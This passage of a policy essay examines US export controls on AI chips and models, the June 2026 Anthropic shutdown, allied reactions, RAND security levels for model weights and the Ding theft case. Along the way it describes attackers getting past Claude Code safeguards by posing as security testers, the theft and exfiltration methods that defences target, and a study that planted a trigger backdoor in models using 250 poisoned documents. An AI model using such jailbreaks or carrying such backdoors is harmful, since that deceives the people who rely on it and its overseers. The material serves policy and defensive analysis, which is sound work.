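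The claim that denying China Nvidia chips funds Huawei's growth also depends on why Huawei doesn't sell more chips now. If Huawei sells everything it can make, an Nvidia sale takes no business from it and adds to China's computing power. On the figures Anthropic cites, Huawei's output is small, which suggests that its sales are limited by production rather than demand. Supporters of exports can reply that guaranteed demand makes it easier for a manufacturer to finance new factories. But Beijing can guarantee that demand by blocking imports, whatever Washington decides.

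Nobody can recall a chip after the sale, either. Exporters reply that hardware ages and that a company that builds its systems around the H200 will want the next model, which Washington can refuse to let them sell. That refusal would matter much less to a military laboratory that already had enough H200s for its work than to a developer racing to train better models. BIS could try to check who was using the chips, but inspections in China need Beijing's cooperation.

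Lost revenue is a weaker objection to denial than it was a few years ago. Nvidia's revenue doubled to $115.8 billion in the October quarter, and licensed sales to China made up about 2 per cent of it. Mint's *Nvidia Q3 results FY27* (2026) reports that the company's $130 billion revenue forecast for the next quarter assumes no data-centre computing revenue from China. As long as customers elsewhere are waiting for chips, Nvidia can sell them the ones it would have sent to Tencent. The objection would become stronger if American companies cut their spending on data centres.

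The two camps disagree less about sales outside China than their slogans suggest, since Amodei's coalition of democracies would also share chips freely. Countries such as Malaysia and the United Arab Emirates are harder cases because they buy American chips but may also host Chinese customers.

### The November 2026 rule

In 2025 BIS planned to replace the Diffusion Rule with a "more streamlined framework" for deploying American AI abroad, according to a regulatory agenda that Chemical Facility Security News (2026) quotes. Its November 2026 rule on remote access to chips instead requires licences for many chip sales to six countries, including Brazil, Singapore and the Emirates, and restricts data centres anywhere that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. Some of the six countries are the sort of customer that the exports programme is meant to win.

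The official language barely changed. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) still declares a commitment to "promoting the global adoption of American technology for legitimate commercial purposes". Some of the substance survived too. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that the rule replaces the Diffusion Rule's worldwide licensing with narrower controls. The rule also exempts certain American-related parties from the new requirement in five of the six countries. This may steer customers there towards renting from American companies, the kind of sale Washington can most easily cut off.

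The rule could make the exports programme more valuable to the companies in it, because they get priority in licensing and many more sales now need a licence. IT之家's *美国推动全栈 AI / SI 技术出海*, a Chinese report on the two announcements, confirms that consortia of both kinds receive this priority. Foreign buyers may be less pleased, because a government that wants a quick decision now has a reason to choose from packages that Washington has approved.

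In another respect, the rule puts the dependence argument into practice. Chinese companies relied on American chips located in other countries, and Washington moved to cut off their access. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the rule "sets everyone back in China", according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China*. His remark is some evidence that this reliance gave Washington leverage, although Chinese companies now have another reason to avoid depending on American chips.

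Using that leverage also strains relations with China. Beijing called the rule economic coercion and promised to protect its interests. Global News' *Trump administration moves to block Chinese remote access to U.S. AI tech* reports that Trump, asked about a dispute between the Treasury and Commerce, suggested Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may have delayed earlier restrictions on a Singapore data-centre company to avoid a "blow up" with China.

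## The case that controls on models fail or cost too much

Most critics of controls on AI models were responding to the June 2026 order against foreign use of two Anthropic models, which led the company to switch them off for everyone for 18 days. It is hard to tell, then, whether they object to controls in general or only to that hasty one. Their arguments also rest on different premises. Someone who thinks a ban achieves nothing need not believe that officials abuse their powers, and an ally who resents losing access may still support shutting out China.

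### Whether a ban denies anything

A ban on one model does little if a rival can get the same ability elsewhere. *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (Cody, 2026) points out that the June order left OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on sale. Cody cites a test by Britain's AI Security Institute in which GPT-5.5 completed a 32-step attack on a corporate network in one of ten attempts. The attack would take an expert about 20 hours. Claude Mythos Preview had already completed the same attack, and succeeded more often.

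This is good evidence against banning Anthropic's models alone, but it doesn't show that a ban on every model of that strength would fail. The difference in success rates also matters, because an attacker who succeeds on half of their attempts needs far fewer of them than one who succeeds on a tenth, and so sets off fewer alarms.

Cody also thinks controls on AI models will fail as earlier controls on software did, because a trained model is a file that someone can send in seconds. In the 1990s American officials classed strong encryption as a munition and investigated Phil Zimmermann, who had written a program for encrypting email. By 1996 the Clinton administration had moved most commercial encryption to the Commerce Department's controls, because nobody could contain published mathematics. In 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement, an export control agreement among 41 countries, added intrusion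 software to its lists. The wording also covered legitimate security testing, and Commerce withdrew its proposed rule after researchers and companies protested.

Cody's comparison fits an open-weight or stolen model much better than a rented one. Anthropic's customers never had the model file. Fable 5 ran on the provider's machines, and Anthropic switched it off in an evening.

His more recent example is harder to answer. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that a group it believed was backed by the Chinese state had used its programming tool, Claude Code, to attack about 30 organisations. The attackers got past the safeguards by posing as a security company running authorised tests. An honest tester might have typed the same requests, so a rule about what users may ask would not have stopped the attackers. This is a reason to check who customers are, which is roughly what access restrictions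 try to do.

Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) argue in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI Industry?* that three years of tightening chip controls failed to create a lasting American lead over China in AI, and may have helped China catch up by forcing it to build cheaper and more self-sufficient AI. On OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, Chinese open-weight models accounted for under 2 per cent of traffic in late 2024 and about 61 per cent of usage among the top models in 2026.

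That figure probably reflects price as much as ability, since a developer who picks a cheap model to sort emails adds to it. The narrowing gap is also weak evidence, because nobody knows how narrow it would be without the controls. Cody himself thinks that limits on lithography machines, which print the circuits on chips, did slow China. Gulf News' *China warns US against imposing a 'technological iron curtain' through export curbs* mentions reports that the November 2026 restrictions had already slowed some Chinese models.

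Graylin and Rosenwasser add that no export list affects the industries where China leads. China refines about 90 per cent of the world's rare earths and is ahead in batteries and power generation. This matters if industrial strength can make up for weaker models, but weaker models could still be a handicap.

Even a short delay could be worth having if Americans used it well. In *The U.S. Is Losing the AI Credibility War—to Itself*, Ferren expects China to obtain an equivalent of Mythos eventually. He wants the United States to repair its software before then, and he complains that the June order interrupted the repairs.

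### Lost defenders and lost customers

After Mythos appeared, the White House hoped that American companies and agencies would fix as many software flaws as possible before adversaries had similar tools. Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for giving selected defenders access, had found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities before the shutdown, according to Cody. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets for AI policy* (2026) reports that more than a hundred cybersecurity leaders signed an open letter saying that defenders routinely use the ability that had alarmed the government.

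This argument is in tension with the first one. If GPT-5.5 was nearly as good as the banned models, defenders could switch to it and lose little, but if they could not replace Mythos, the order probably denied attackers something too. A critic can reply that defenders had built their work around one model and lost time by switching partway through, but that disruption is temporary.

Ferren would give these tools to as many defenders as possible, even if some malicious users also got them. He compares this to bug bounties, which pay outsiders to report flaws and make software safer even though they expose its weaknesses. The comparison depends on someone installing the fix. A large bank may do so within days, but a small water utility may run the old version for years, and an attacker with the same model can find the flaw in that time. Ferren partly accounts for this by asking the government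 to help test industrial control systems and widely used open-source software.

American security also depends on defenders abroad. Ferren gives the example of Japan, where US bases rely on local power, water and communications. A few Indian agencies and companies had begun testing Mythos on their own systems in early June. The head of one Indian security firm told Financial Express that the withdrawal of Mythos had created a "dangerous asymmetry of defence" (*Anthropic curbs revive sovereign AI debate*).

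The commercial damage is harder to measure. In *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, Rasser (2026) notes that American models already cost more than slightly weaker Chinese ones, so each unpredictable interruption gives customers another reason to leave. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer that sued over the order, told the court that losing access was making its business less viable. Rasser does not say how many customers left for good.

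Much of the harm came from the order's design. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so American hospitals and banks would have lost the models along with everyone else. A control that let the company keep serving customers it had already vetted would have done much less harm. Ferren supports narrower measures against China, including action against distillation and tighter enforcement of the chip rules.

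### What allies learned

Allied governments learned that an American official could take away a service overnight without consulting them. A European Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said that emergency measures must "not be discriminatory against partners", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*. He called the episode another illustration of why Europe needed to strengthen its technological sovereignty. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, reportedly warned other G7 leaders about relying on American models.

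Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* points to an inconsistency in Washington's position. A presidential memorandum states that no vendor should be able to disable an AI system that American forces depend on for their missions. Yet the government compelled Anthropic to cut off allied governments in the same way.

After the US order, Sridhar Vembu, the founder of the Indian software company Zoho, urged his government to get Indian organisations to use smaller open-source models, "both Indian and Chinese" (The Indian Express, *Anthropic halts access to new AI models after US order*, 2026). Others wanted India to build its own models. *Anthropic's model shutdown just handed India's sovereign AI movement its strongest argument yet* (Stan, 2026) describes proposals for a $5 billion annual fund. Several of the most outspoken commentators, including the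 head of the Indian developer Sarvam AI, would gain from such spending.

In Britain, a group of companies including BAE Systems and Babcock announced plans for a "fully sovereign frontier AI model", according to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI. This is an industry project, not a government decision.

Some of the foreign models linked to the order were in development before it. Graylin and Rosenwasser list three responses: a new model from the Chinese developer Z.ai the next day, one from Rio de Janeiro's city government a day later, and a Japanese model advertised as free of export control risk. Training a frontier model takes longer than a day or two, so the order changed at most the timing and advertising of the first two. RUSI also mentions Latam-GPT, a Latin American model, but Chile's president announced it in February, four months before the order.

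It is also unclear whether customers will follow their politicians. Raconteur's *Despite Fable 5 warning, European firms resist AI sovereignty* quotes Francesca Musiani of France's National Centre for Scientific Research, who finds that most European businesses still put productivity and performance first, although they worry about sovereignty more than before. The defence company Thales, whose British arm joined the sovereign-model project, had signed a partnership with Google Cloud in May.

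Building an alternative is also expensive. The head of one Indian research lab called a model like Fable "a compute and funding game", and experts put the cost for India at tens of billions of dollars. European researchers disagree about whether to try. Konrad Rieck of TU Berlin wants Europe to develop and run its own models. Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute thinks Europe can't compete and should secure access through contracts, linked to investment in data centres and backed by trade threats. A contract with Anthropic would not have helped in June, because the company had to obey the order. Röttger's plan therefore depends heavily on the threats.

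For many countries, the realistic substitute is therefore an open-weight model, often a Chinese one. The Chinese government couldn't switch it off, but the developer could withhold the weights of its next model. Matthias Hein of the University of Tübingen warns against counting on companies to keep publishing weights.

The allies' complaint is strongest against orders that treat them like adversaries. Amodei's coalition of democracies would exempt them, which would answer most of the complaint. But even a measure aimed at China can affect partners, as the November 2026 rule affects chip buyers in Singapore and Brazil.

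### Power without published reasons

A person could think the June order was wise and still object to how officials made it. The Atlantic Council article argues that the United States has no clear, public process for restricting a private company's model. Anthropic reportedly had as little as ninety minutes to comply. It later got the order withdrawn by promising, among other things, to coordinate with the government on future models. The two sides negotiated this privately, so the next company can't tell what Washington would ask of it. The Brennan Center, an American law and policy institute, adds that the president had called for classified testing ten days before the order, too recently for the government to have started it.

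Such discretion lets officials favour one company or punish another. Anthropic had tried to restrict what the Pentagon could do with its models, and in March the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. Rasser writes that some people would call the June order retaliation, though his argument doesn't depend on that, and the public record doesn't settle the question. OpenAI gained an advantage while Anthropic's models were offline, but Graylin and Rosenwasser report that the administration then extended the restrictions to OpenAI's GPT-5.6, which is some evidence against favouritism.

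RUSI places the episode in a wider pattern that scholars call securitisation. Officials present an issue as an existential threat, which justifies exceptional measures and moves the decision to a small group outside ordinary politics. RUSI particularly fears that each developer will have to bargain alone with the US government. A company that carries the Pentagon's label is poorly placed to refuse a government request for "voluntary" early access to its models.

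The government's best reply is that some of this must stay secret, because publishing a jailbreak shows others how to use it. An anonymous White House official also told Politico that the administration had spent hours "begging" Anthropic to cooperate before turning to export controls. The need for secrecy may justify withholding technical details, but not the standard that officials apply. The European Union's AI Act, for instance, gives regulators published powers to demand information from developers and evaluate their models.

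This objection applies fully to an is-informed letter about any product, but hardly applies to a chip rule that BIS publishes with its reasons.

### Beijing's charge of containment

Chinese officials say that security is a pretext and that American controls are meant to hold China back, an objection that better drafting would not answer. When the Biden administration announced its Diffusion Rule in January 2025, the foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun accused it of misusing export controls to suppress China and called AI "a shared asset of all humanity", according to Shine's *China to take actions to safeguard interests against US AI restrictions*. In July 2026 the commerce ministry called threats of sanctions over distillation "AI hegemony", as Xinhua reports in *China urges U.S. to stop threatening sanctions against Chinese AI firms* (2026).

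The ministry argued that Chinese developers had done their own basic research, and noted that some had released models at nearly the same time as American companies. That timing is consistent with either independent work or fast copying. The ministry also said that many American companies had themselves distilled Chinese models, but it didn't name any.

Beijing has used much the same wording against very different measures. Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026) reports that, after the November rule on rented chips, Guo said Washington kept "overstretching" the concept of national security. The commerce ministry had used the same expression in October, when Washington told federal civilian agencies to stop using Chinese AI (Beijing Review's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026)). The chip rule could slow Chinese developers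 down, while the October order mostly means they lose some American government customers.

Beijing's strongest evidence comes from Washington's bargaining. BIS suspended its rule on subsidiaries of listed companies after trade talks with China. *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian's Regular Press Conference on June 17, 2026* (2026), the Chinese ministry's transcript, records a reporter's question about reports that Commerce had held off listing DeepSeek and other companies to avoid raising tensions. Officials' willingness to trade a measure away makes it look less necessary. However, governments often give up some security in one area to protect it in another, and China can retaliate.

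Some supporters of controls do want to contain China's AI. Amodei's September essay says a Chinese lead would be a grave danger, and the state-run Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook", according to The Korea Times' *Beijing bristles at AI executive's 'fearmongering' about China* (2026). But Amodei wants containment because he fears what China would do with the lead, and he could be sincere about that even if he is wrong about the danger.

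Beijing treats AI as a security matter too. Chen Yixin, a senior Chinese security official, warned that AI in hostile hands could threaten the political system and critical infrastructure. Gulf News reports that China has also proposed its own export controls on AI tools that can hack and were trained on sensitive data. That makes it hard for Beijing to maintain that security is only ever an excuse for such controls, though it can still argue that American controls go much further than the danger requires.

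### Steps between inaction and a shutdown

Rasser, a vice president at the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American policy group, accepts much of the criticism but still wants the government to be able to restrict a dangerous model. He proposes matching the remedy to the problem:

- For a narrow jailbreak, the developer would patch the model and monitor its use.
- If a model gave moderate help to people misusing it, the developer could keep offering it on conditions, with narrower access and more logging.
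- If users could get around the safeguards on a high-risk ability, the government would restrict access temporarily and require a fix.
- An acute threat to national security would lead to an emergency order and a classified review.

An independent agency created by Congress would choose the step. It would normally review a model for 30 days before release, alongside the developer's testing. If a credible, acute threat emerged later, the agency would have 72 hours to check the claim before imposing a temporary order, and 30 days to publish or otherwise record a written determination. The government would bear the burden of proof, a court could review the result, and an order would lapse if the agency missed its deadline.

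Three days is little time to examine a frontier model. Rasser answers that the agency would be checking only one specific claim, and could compare it with results from its earlier review. He would build the agency on the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which has completed more than 40 evaluations but has only about 30 staff. The centre has received roughly $30 million in total since 2024, and he cites an estimate that a properly equipped one would need $84 million a year.

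A company could also capture such an agency, or a president could pressure it. Rasser's safeguards include staggered terms for its leaders, unclassified findings and funding from Congress instead of industry fees. He says these would at least improve on what happened in June, when Amazon's chief executive took his researchers' findings about a competitor's models straight to the Treasury secretary. The Atlantic Council article proposes keeping BIS as the enforcer but letting it act only on a written finding from the centre, with the evidence sent to congressional committees within 48 hours. The article warns that companies may stop sharing information voluntarily if it can trigger a ban. Rasser's compulsory review would reduce that problem.

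The ladder alone would not have settled the June dispute. Anthropic described the jailbreak as a request to read some code and fix its flaws, which would put it on the lowest step. Officials who saw it as a way to unlock a cyberweapon would have put it on one of the top two. Rasser's agency would have had to decide who was right, but the models could have stayed online for the three days it took to check.

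Rasser's proposal also gives allies a reason to stay with American models. They could rely on the agency's published reviews, and Washington could later recognise theirs, which would spare companies from repeating the same tests in each country. He leaves aligning export controls until last, as a long-term aim. That order seems sensible, because an ally that lost access in June would probably want to see the new process restrain Washington before adopting Washington's restrictions.

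## Theft of model weights and tampering inside the developer

Export orders and licensing rules can restrict a model only while its developer controls the weights. If a foreign intelligence service copied them, Washington could no longer cut off that service's access to the model. People who want to sell American AI abroad and people who want to keep it from China therefore both depend on developers' security. Outsiders can't easily judge how well that security would hold up against a capable state, because developers keep most details of their defences private and intelligence services don't disclose successful thefts.

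### RAND's scale

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) provides the usual standard for grading a developer's security by the kind of attacker it should stop. It sorts attackers into five classes by skill and resources, and sets out what a developer would need to withstand each class. The report draws on interviews with more than 30 people, including security staff at frontier AI companies and government specialists.

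| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Multifactor login, regular software updates, access logs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers, guarded data centres, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Approval by several people for sensitive actions, restricted software for using the weights, two independent layers of defence |
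| SL4 | Leading states' standard operations | Isolated storage, hardware limits on outgoing data, encrypted computing, vetting of investors, four layers |
| SL5 | Leading states' top-priority operations | Storage on a completely separate network, formal verification of key hardware, protection for key staff, eight layers |

Each level includes everything below it. Higher levels add more layers of defence because a state may have a stock of software flaws that nobody else knows about, so a developer has to assume that some defences will fail.

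Whether a developer needs SL4 or SL5 depends on how skilled a state's hackers are and how much the state wants the model. SL4 is meant to stop the kind of operation that an agency can run more than a hundred times a year, while SL5 is meant to stop the handful of operations that are a leading state's top priorities. If Amodei is right that frontier AI will become the main source of military power, stealing a frontier model would surely be among that handful. A government that expected only a modest advantage might not risk its best tools on the theft, and then SL4 might be enough.

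RAND lists 38 ways to gain access to model weights, in nine categories. Many are ordinary hacking, such as tricking an employee into giving up a password or attacking software that the company has not updated. Others involve suppliers, bribery, extortion, planting a job candidate, breaking into the building or a military takeover. RAND found that attackers had already used the vast majority of these methods somewhere. Some are cheap, such as a $180 USB cable that gives an attacker full remote control of a computer.

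A developer has to defend against all of these methods, because a thief needs only one that works. Encrypting the main servers achieves little if a researcher has left a second copy somewhere less protected. RAND judged that eight of the 38 methods are probably beyond criminals and insiders but feasible for states. A company whose security team has only dealt with criminals may have no defence against those eight.

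RAND's feasibility ratings probably make theft look easier than it would be at a top developer. The experts rated each method against an average technology company with SL1 security, and they counted an attack as a success even if it only brought the thief closer to the weights. But they could rate only the methods they knew about, and state hackers often go undetected for years.

The experts also disagreed most about leading states, the attackers of greatest concern here. Some thought the extra expense of SL4 and SL5 would be unnecessary because SL3 would be enough to keep everyone out. Others thought it would be futile because no system could seriously hinder a leading state's top-priority operation.

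### The level developers have reached

In 2024 RAND concluded that SL5 was not yet possible. Some of the necessary equipment did not exist, and RAND did not believe a company could use off-the-shelf products to defend an internet-connected system against a determined state. It expected developers to need help from national security agencies.

Developers do not seem to have reached SL5 since then. The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, runs a task force that works with developers and data-centre companies on this level. The institute reports in *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* that even the best current practice at frontier developers falls short of SL5, and it thinks that, on the present course, AI will probably be automating AI research before any developer gets there. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues have started turning RAND's outline into a detailed standard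 for AI data centres in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, but the May 2026 text is only a first revision.

*Closing the AI Security Gap*, a newsletter essay about companies' internal models, gives an outside estimate that frontier developers' security is broadly equivalent to SL3, near the middle of the scale. Senator Banks asked the Treasury how hard it would be for China to steal an undisclosed model. If this estimate is right, most Chinese hackers would fail, but the best state teams might well succeed.

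The estimate is plausible but hard to check. In *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, a leader of the SL5 Task Force says that nobody publicly states which level companies have reached. The speaker adds that weights are sometimes still on researchers' own hardware and laptops, which RAND would rule out at SL2. A company with well-secured data centres could still make that mistake, and a single overall grade would hide it.

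Anthropic's defences, as the company describes them, also fall in the middle of the scale. When it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, the company reported more than 100 security controls, including a requirement that two people approve any access to the weights. It aimed these controls mainly at sophisticated attackers outside government and did not claim that they would stop a state programme that specifically targeted the company.

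### What people have taken so far

There are publicly documented cases of people stealing AI research secrets and of people using a frontier model without permission, but none of a state stealing a frontier model's weights.

The best-documented theft of research secrets is that of Linwei Ding, the Google engineer whose conviction Banks and Grassley cited to the AI companies. Ding joined Google in 2019. In May 2022 he began uploading confidential files to his personal Google Cloud account, and he continued for about a year. According to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, he took more than 2,000 pages describing Google's AI chips, its networking equipment and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer for training models. The files would have helped someone build the computing system for training a frontier model,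 but the trade secrets in the case did not include a model's weights.

While still at Google, Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of Rongshu, a Chinese start-up, and then founded his own start-up, Zhisuan. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* reports that a Zhisuan document proposed to replicate and upgrade Google's platform. Prosecutors said that while he was in China promoting the company, he had an intern use his Google badge to make it appear that he was at the office. He downloaded the files to his own computer in December 2023 and resigned less than two weeks later.

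In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. To prove economic espionage, the government has to show that the thief knew or intended that the theft would benefit a foreign government. Prosecutors pointed to Ding's application for a state-sponsored talent programme in Shanghai, in which he wrote that he planned to help China reach an international level in computing power.

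In August the judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out the espionage convictions. The charges covered the period from May 2022 to April 2023, but Ding did not apply to the programme until late 2023. Chhabria found no indication that Ding's Chinese colleagues were affiliated with the government or that Ding meant to give officials the secrets. At most, the evidence suggested that by the end of 2023 Ding had developed "an intent to make money off the Chinese government", according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026).

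The trade-secret convictions remained. On 1 September, Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison and two years of supervised release, and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). The standard range was zero to six months. Chhabria exceeded it because he thought it did not fully reflect the seriousness of what Ding had done, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding*. Ding is appealing his conviction, and the Justice Department is appealing the dismissal of the espionage charges.

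In October the State Department imposed sanctions on five companies tied to him: Zhisuan, the Chinese start-up incubator MiraclePlus and three firms linked to MiraclePlus. The department said MiraclePlus had given Zhisuan seed money in exchange for a stake. MiraclePlus denied investing in Zhisuan, according to The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case*. China's commerce ministry protested the sanctions, saying the country's achievements in AI had nothing to do with stolen trade secrets, according to Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026).

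The Ding case is good evidence that one employee could copy a leading developer's secrets for a year. It is much weaker evidence of Chinese state espionage, unless the appeal court restores the convictions that Chhabria threw out. The deemed-export rule did not limit what Google could show Ding, because he had been a permanent resident since 2021.

Research secrets are also harder to guard than weights. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* points out that they are spread across source code, documents and messages, and that someone can reveal one in a short conversation or by letting a visitor see a screen. It identifies 44 ways to obtain these secrets. An intruder reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messaging system in 2023 and obtained private information about its technology. RAND still thinks companies can reduce the risk substantially, and that most frontier developers may already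 be taking many of the simpler measures.

In the Mythos case, by contrast, people used a model but are not known to have copied it. Bloomberg reported on 21 April 2026 that a small group in a private online forum had gained access to Claude Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it. One member worked as a contractor for Anthropic, according to Fortune (2026). The group apparently guessed the model's web address from the pattern Anthropic had used for other models. Fortune adds that some of what the group knew about Anthropic's practices came from an earlier leak at Mercor, a start-up that helps companies train AI.

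The Next Web reports that the group gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration. The group had used the model regularly, though reportedly not for hacking. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through a supplier's systems and had no indication that the activity had gone any further. A separate claim that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos came up in connection with the June 2026 export order.

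Unauthorised use is less damaging than theft of the weights because the developer can still end it. But Anthropic had restricted Mythos because of what it could do in the wrong hands, and a few hobbyists apparently gained access without any state's help. They did so through a supplier, and RAND's SL3 calls for a supply chain as secure as the company itself, so it is doubtful that Anthropic met SL3 in this respect, however secure its own servers were.

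RAND notes that the weights of a Meta model leaked in 2023 and those of a model from the French developer Mistral leaked in early 2024. In both cases the developer had already given copies to outsiders, and nobody has shown that a state was involved.

The lack of any documented theft by a state is only mildly reassuring. Security experts told RAND that the vast majority of top-level state operations they knew of had never become public, and a state that had stolen a model would have good reason to use it quietly. Chinese developers' efforts to copy American models by training on their answers are some evidence against theft, since the developers would have less reason to do this if they already had the weights. However, an intelligence service might steal a model for its own hackers and never share it with a commercial developer.

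### Making theft slow and difficult

A frontier model's weights take up a lot of storage, so a developer can slow their theft by limiting how fast data leaves its servers. Suppose an intruder has broken into a server that holds a one-terabyte weight file. At 10 megabytes a second, copying the file takes about 28 hours. If the developer limits outgoing data to 100 kilobytes a second, copying it takes about 116 days, which gives the security team much more time to notice.

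The limit is practical because a model's answers are tiny compared with its weights. A 500-word answer takes up about three kilobytes, so a limit of 100 kilobytes a second allows about 30 answers a second. That would suit a research team but not a popular service, which would need many servers with separate limits. An intruder who could copy different parts of the file from ten servers at once would need about 12 days, or about three if the file could also be compressed to a quarter of its size. The limit therefore has to apply to the whole system, and someone has to watch for unusual traffic.

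RAND's experts argued heatedly about limits on outgoing data. Some thought them extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought them ineffective and very disruptive. Which view is right probably depends on how much data a system legitimately needs to send. RAND includes the limits at SL4 and wants developers to build them into the hardware, because an intruder who controls a server might be able to change a software setting. Anthropic said in May 2025 that it had begun limiting outgoing data from the systems that hold its weights.

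Two-person approval is meant to stop a lone insider, or someone with a stolen password, from taking the weights. A researcher who wants to move them to another cluster submits a request, and the system releases the file only after a colleague has checked and approved the request. A foreign intelligence service would then have to recruit or deceive two people. The rule would probably not have stopped Ding, who took technical documents, because engineers can't ask for a colleague's approval every time they open one.

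Approvals slow research, because researchers run many experiments and each approval interrupts two people. Some of RAND's experts insisted that a developer can't protect its weights unless it limits access to a few dozen people at most. Others thought that unnecessary or unworkable. RAND suggests a compromise in which researchers work through restricted software that lets them run experiments on the model but makes the weights difficult to copy. This seems the most promising way to reduce the conflict between security and research, since most researchers need to use the weights but few need a copy.

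Ordinary encryption protects a file in storage or in transit. But the computer has to decrypt the weights to run the model, and an intruder who controls the computer might read them then. Confidential computing addresses this by decrypting the weights only inside a protected part of the processor, which receives the key only after the processor proves that it is running approved software. In principle, even the server's administrator can't see the weights.

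The experts overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing would be a major improvement, although in mid-2024 RAND did not consider it ready for everyday use. Confidential computing would not have prevented the Mythos incident, because people who can send questions to a model don't need to see its weights to use it.

The most drastic defence is isolation. At SL5, any weights that are not serving customers stay on a network with no outside connection, and strict rules stop even authorised staff from carrying large amounts of data out of the room. Attackers have sometimes breached isolated networks, most famously to sabotage Iran's nuclear programme, but doing so takes much more effort than attacking an online server.

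A model on sale can't be isolated in this way, since customers reach it over the internet. RAND proposes that developers create a device for it, similar to the tamper-resistant hardware in which banks keep cryptographic keys. The device would let requests in and answers out but keep the weights inside. The undisclosed models that worry AFPI have no customers, so they look easier to isolate. But companies' own staff use these models, and a model that helps write a company's software is much less useful if it can't connect to the company's network.

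Isolation would slow research in smaller ways too. At SL5, an engineer could not connect a laptop to a failed system to find the fault, even during a serious outage. If only one developer accepted such delays, it would risk falling behind its American competitors. RAND expects some of the security work to take years, so a company can't put it off until a model is obviously dangerous.

The SL5 Task Force wants American developers to prepare so that they can switch to SL5 within three to six months of deciding to do so. According to Foresight Institute's *Lisa Thiergart*, a profile of one of the task force's leaders, the group hopes to increase the chance that frontier developers are protected against state attacks by 2028. Preparing this way would spare researchers the slowdown until SL5 was necessary, but someone would have to recognise the danger three to six months in advance, and switching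 would not recover a model that had already been stolen.

In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Sella Nevo, who led RAND's study of model weights, proposes a national effort and warns that AI will increasingly help attackers with fewer resources. If he is right, a developer that stays at SL3 will become less secure, because criminals will be able to do some of what only states can do now.

### Help from the government

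The presidential memorandum that Just Security criticised over the Anthropic shutdown also offers developers help with security. Under the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), the Pentagon, the Energy Department, the director of national intelligence and the National Security Agency had 120 days to set up partnerships with willing companies. The deadline fell in early October 2026. The partnerships may include:

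- intelligence about threats;
- joint exercises in which testers attack AI systems to find weaknesses;
- help with vetting staff;
- security research that companies could not carry out alone;
- better physical and digital protection for data centres;
- technical support similar to what defence contractors receive.

Intelligence about threats may be the most valuable of these. A company can hire good engineers and improve its physical security, but it is unlikely to discover on its own that a foreign service has chosen one of its suppliers as a way in. The joint research also fits RAND's view that developers would probably need help from the national security agencies to reach SL5.

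The memorandum does not require companies to take part, reach a particular security level, or report a theft. Banks and Grassley also asked the companies about reporting thefts. Help under the memorandum depends on available funding, and the list describes what the agencies may offer, so two companies could receive very different help.

Distrust may also discourage developers from working with the government on security, since doing so means showing it their weaknesses. Under the same memorandum, agencies must end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. A developer already at odds with the Pentagon, as Anthropic was, might hesitate to let officials test its defences, even if it badly needed the help.

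### Tampering with a model

The memorandum also tells agencies to make sure that no company or adversary can, without the government's knowledge and approval, materially modify an AI system that American forces depend on. A limit on outgoing data can hinder the theft of model weights, because the file is very large, but it would not stop a saboteur, who may only need to get something small in. The saboteur could be an employee who alters the training data or the weights, or an outsider who publishes doctored web pages and hopes that the developer collects them.

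RAND left tampering out of its study of model weights, so a developer's SL grade does not measure its protection against that danger. Some of the same safeguards would still help, especially limits on who can access the weights and regular checks for unexpected changes to systems.

In 2025 researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute tested how many doctored training documents it would take to plant a hidden behaviour in a model. The documents were meant to make the model produce gibberish whenever a prompt contained a certain phrase. The researchers trained models with 600 million to 13 billion weights.

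About 250 doctored documents were enough at every model size. The largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest, so the doctored documents were a far smaller share of their data. Many people had assumed that an attacker would need to control a certain percentage of the training data, which for a large model would mean a huge number of documents. Even one person without a state's resources could easily produce a few hundred.

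The study did not show that a state could use 250 documents to steer a deployed frontier model. The models it tested were probably much smaller than today's frontier models, and the researchers did not know whether the pattern would continue. Gibberish is also simple to teach and harmless in most settings. A state would want something subtler, such as code with a hidden flaw that the model writes only for certain users, and it would want the model to behave normally in every test.

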